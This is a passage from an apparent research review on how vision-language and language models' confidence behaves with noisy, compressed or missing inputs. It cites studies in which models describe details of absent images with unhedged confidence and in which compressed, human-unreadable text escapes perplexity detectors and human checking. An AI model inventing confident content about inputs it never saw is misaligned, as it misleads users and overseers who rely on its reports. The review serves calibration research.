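Token probability can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models on degraded photographs and found that token probability did this with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while the same model's stated confidence did no better than chance. Neither this study nor Müller and colleagues' tests whether agreement between repeated answers drops when nobody could recognise the input. A model that gives the same baseless answer every time would show 100% agreement.

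### Text that people struggle to read

Some text is hard for people to read even though it contains all the information a model needs. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents for another model without regard for human readers. The compressed texts mix languages, symbols and abbreviations. In one court judgment, "lend qual=>Joint liab" means that a company that lent out its business qualification is jointly liable.

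In a small test with ten passages and 30 questions, university students answered less accurately from the compressed text than from the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed highly accurate. Other models could often read the text too. On a larger set of 214 questions, a DeepSeek model answered 94.4% correctly from the original passages, 90.2% from GPT-5.4's compressed versions and 69.6% from Kimi's.

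Zhu and colleagues also measured how unusual the text looked to language models, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average over tokens of −ln(probability of the token))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Llama-3-8B's perplexity was 9.6 on the original passages and 176.6 on the compressed ones. A detector that flags high perplexity would therefore reject text that a capable model can use to answer correctly.

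The opposite mismatch also occurs. Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026), who present *Glitter*, a tool for checking the readability of administrative documents, point out that some texts are highly predictable to language models but incomprehensible to readers. Low perplexity therefore does not guarantee that a person could check the model's answer against the text.

Searches can also produce unreadable text. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search that turns a sentence into a string that looks like gibberish but that a model can translate back. Models fine-tuned on such strings performed about as well as models fine-tuned on ordinary text. This is stronger evidence that the strings contain usable information than a model's answer staying the same would be. Ilyas and colleagues found something similar with faint image patterns.

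The closest text counterpart to Borji's static would be a string with no recoverable meaning that still produces a confident answer. But a model does not have to answer such a string. In an example from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B settled on telling the user that the text was unreadable and asking for clarification, although it kept redrafting that reply. One example does not show how often models do this.

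### Answers about noisy or missing images

*Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested the stated confidence of three older vision-language models (GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus) on questions about corrupted images. In one case, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on an animal's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise to the image, it reported nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. According to the summary in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the severity of the corruption, and the models remained overconfident throughout.

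Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,017 science questions that normally come with a picture, both with and without the pictures. They used the highest softmax probability among the answer options as the model's confidence. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 48.6% and raised ECE from 0.305 to 0.377.

If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. That gives about 85% with the pictures and 86% without them, so removing every picture hardly changed its average confidence. ECE rose because accuracy fell, which could not happen under Borji's scoring. An ECE of 0.377 is a clear warning, but computing it requires the correct answers, and it was already high with the pictures present.

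Kim and colleagues then trained a small module that uses the question to generate a substitute for the missing image information. With every picture missing, this reduced ECE to 0.094 and raised accuracy to 56.8%. Plain black or white images did not give the same improvement. Better calibration is useful if the model has to answer, but this training rewards correct answers and does not teach the model to report that the picture is missing.

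*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a missing image on their own. The researchers wrote 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the absent image, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions common in model evaluations, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models. The researchers judged confidence by whether an answer's wording expressed uncertainty; they did not measure a probability.

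The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image without supplying any image, 200 times for each kind. The diagnoses varied widely and often included serious conditions such as melanoma. Low agreement between repeated answers might therefore reveal some invented answers that sound certain individually, but the researchers did not test this as a detection method.

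Refusal rates vary greatly between models and between types of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused to answer when given no image. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting objects. A refusal does not necessarily mean the model detected a problem with the image. In *VisionTrap* (2025), which used surreal pictures and unanswerable questions, PaliGemma gave the same stock reply to most of the 500 questions, saying that it was not trained to answer.

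### Which answers count as correct without an image

A model can correctly answer a question about an image it was never given. Asadi and colleagues found that four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy across six benchmarks without any images. They also trained a text-only model on chest X-ray questions that scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average, using only patterns in the wording of the questions and answers.

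Guessing explains some of the correct answers that models give without seeing the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that at least one of five models was right without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions. For multiple-choice questions the rate was 61.0%, below the 69.9% expected from five models guessing at random. For open-ended questions it was 17.5%, which is harder to attribute to random guessing.

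As with altered photographs, ECE depends on what counts as correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without their images, always with 90% confidence, and 50 answers match the answer key. ECE is 0.40 if the key is the standard, but 0.90 if the only correct response is that the image is missing. A model that declines all 100 questions has no confident answers to score, so researchers have to report ECE together with the share of questions the model declined.

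Vision-language models also allow a test that ordinary image classifiers do not, because they still have a question to answer when the image is removed. *HalluPrism* (2026) replaces the image with a blank one and measures how much of the model's confidence remains. If confidence is 95% with the photograph and 94% with the blank image, the photograph probably contributed little. This test could detect answers that come from the wording of the question. It would not detect static optimised to produce a particular answer, because the confidence would depend on the static and would fall when a blank image replaced it.

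Energy scores are largely untested in this area. Feng and colleagues, Freiberger and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues could all read their models' logits, but none of them report energy scores. Feng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also do not report ECE for their shortened or compressed text. The closest evidence that language models share the failure is therefore high softmax confidence on shortened questions and on questions without their images. The researchers did not produce either kind of input by searching for the highest possible confidence.
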